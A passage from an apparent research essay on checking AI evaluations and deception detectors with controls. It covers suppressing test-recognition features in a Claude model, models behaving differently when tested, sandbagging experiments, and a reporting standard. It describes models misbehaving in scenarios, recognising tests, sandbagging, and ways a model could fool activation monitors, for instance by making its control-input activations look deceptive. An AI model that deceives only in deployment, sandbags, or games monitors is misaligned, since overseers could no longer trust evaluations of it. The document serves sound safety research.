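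Researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to this recognition. Ten were SAE features, such as one for fake or suspicious content, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. The model misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios with some directions suppressed, but in only 0–5% with most of them. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features and saw no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the strongest effects did not come merely from disturbing the network.

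The random-feature control has limits. A single random feature with no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, so it can't be clearly distinguished from the many directions with rates of a few per cent. The random vectors were as long as those for the chosen SAE features, but the researchers did not scale the four contrast directions to the same length. Random features may also be rarely active in these scenarios, so features that are as active there as the chosen ones but concern something else, such as office email, would be a closer match. Anthropic acknowledges that the chosen directions might mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, and a comparison with random features can't rule this out.

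The system card also reports which features became more active between an early version of the model and the final one. The feature for fake or suspicious content was among the top five in all four sets of tempting scenarios. The controls were random chat questions and text from the model's original training. Activity changed little on the training text, and on the chat questions the largest increases were in features for chat formatting. The rise in the "fake" feature was therefore not a general change. However, the chat questions lacked the emails and tools of the test scenarios, so similar scenarios without the temptation would have been a better control.

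None of the features with the largest changes related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic describes these experiments as "far from airtight" and does not treat the absence as proof. One reason for caution is that the experiments compared two versions of the same model, so a deception feature equally active in both would not have shown up as a change.

Later system cards continued this work. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, mention that the Claude Opus 4.6 card used contrasting prompts to isolate relevant features, because many SAE features respond only to syntax or particular tokens. Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that model's system card, the pipeline flagged transcripts with activations in the 99th percentile for features related to concepts such as deception and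 reward hacking, then grouped and filtered them. If the percentile is calculated from the same transcripts, the pipeline flags the top 1% for each feature whether or not anything is wrong. This is a sensible way to choose which transcripts to read, but the number of flags is not evidence of how often the model misbehaves.

### A model that behaves differently in deployment

All of these tests may be misleading if a model can tell when it is being tested, and there is already some evidence of this problem. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from a common honesty benchmark looked like ones they would meet in deployment. Most of the models rated most groups of these prompts much less plausible than a control set from real users. A capable model could lie clumsily in tests and more subtly in deployment, and the tests would then overstate how often its lies would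 be detected in deployment.

Taylor and colleagues describe a related dilemma. The model must certainly be behaving honestly on the control inputs, but those inputs must also resemble the ones on which it might not be. The closer the resemblance, the harder it is to be certain of the model's honesty. A model could also exploit the comparison by having activations that look deceptive on the control inputs, so that its activations elsewhere do not stand out.

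This objection is more serious for some of the four claims than for others. A developer who measures false alarms on deployment traffic has no gap between test and deployment, at least until the traffic or the model changes. The objection is most serious for the argument from silence, because known positives almost always come from tests.

Using several methods can help if their failures are independent. Three detectors that each miss 30% of deceptive responses would then together miss only 2.7%. If all three miss the same responses, combining them doesn't help. Detectors that researchers calibrated on the same artificial lies are likely to miss the same responses, so adding a fourth control set of the same kind contributes less than adding a different kind of evidence. For example, Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 with a method that turns activations into written explanations. The explanations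 suggested that the model sometimes recognised tests without saying so, and the researchers checked the findings with independent methods.

Interventions address the objection more directly. Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests to observe the model in something closer to its deployed state. The rate of misbehaviour rose but stayed below that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11%. Suppressing a few directions may not reproduce real deployment, but the result still counts against the idea that the model behaved well only because it recognised tests.

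A developer who only needs to know what a model can do doesn't have to detect sandbagging if an intervention restores the model's full performance. In the sandbagging game, training on one correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on it. This training didn't reliably identify sandbaggers, because it also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

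Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes (the "strong hope"), but could plausibly be one useful tool among many (the "weak hope"). The evidence on controls supports a similar conclusion. Limited claims about known traffic can be well supported today, but a claim that nothing is wrong needs known positives, which nobody has yet.

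### A reporting standard

A reader can judge such a claim only if the researcher reports both sides of the comparison. The table lists the minimum to report, with invented results for the alarm in the swapped example. Ranges are 95% intervals.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The inputs the claim covers | All 1,000,000 responses in one month of deployment |
| Sampling rule | How inputs entered each test, and with what probability | 300 of the 10,089 alarms, drawn at random |
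| Known positives | How researchers produced and verified them, and the detection rate for each kind | 54 of 60 trained lies detected (90%; 79% to 96%) |
| Several types of control | The false-alarm rate for each type | Matched honest reports: 5 of 100 (2% to 11%). Fiction about lying: 40 of 100 (30% to 50%) |
| Base-rate-corrected precision | The share of alarms that are real at the true base rate | 3 of the 300 alarms (1%; 0.2% to 2.9%) |
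| Negative controls | The same test with random features or shuffled labels | The best of 19 random features detected 4 of the 60 lies |

If the researcher can't read a random sample of alarms, she should calculate what share of them would be real at several plausible base rates. She should also choose the threshold before seeing the test results, and set it using the same unit the alarm will be used on, whether a token, a turn or a whole conversation.

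With these results, about one in 100 flagged responses would be a lie, compared with one in 10,000 responses picked at random. The feature would be well worth using to decide which responses people should read. It would not justify calling the other 989,911 responses honest, unless the 60 trained lies resemble those the developer is worried about.
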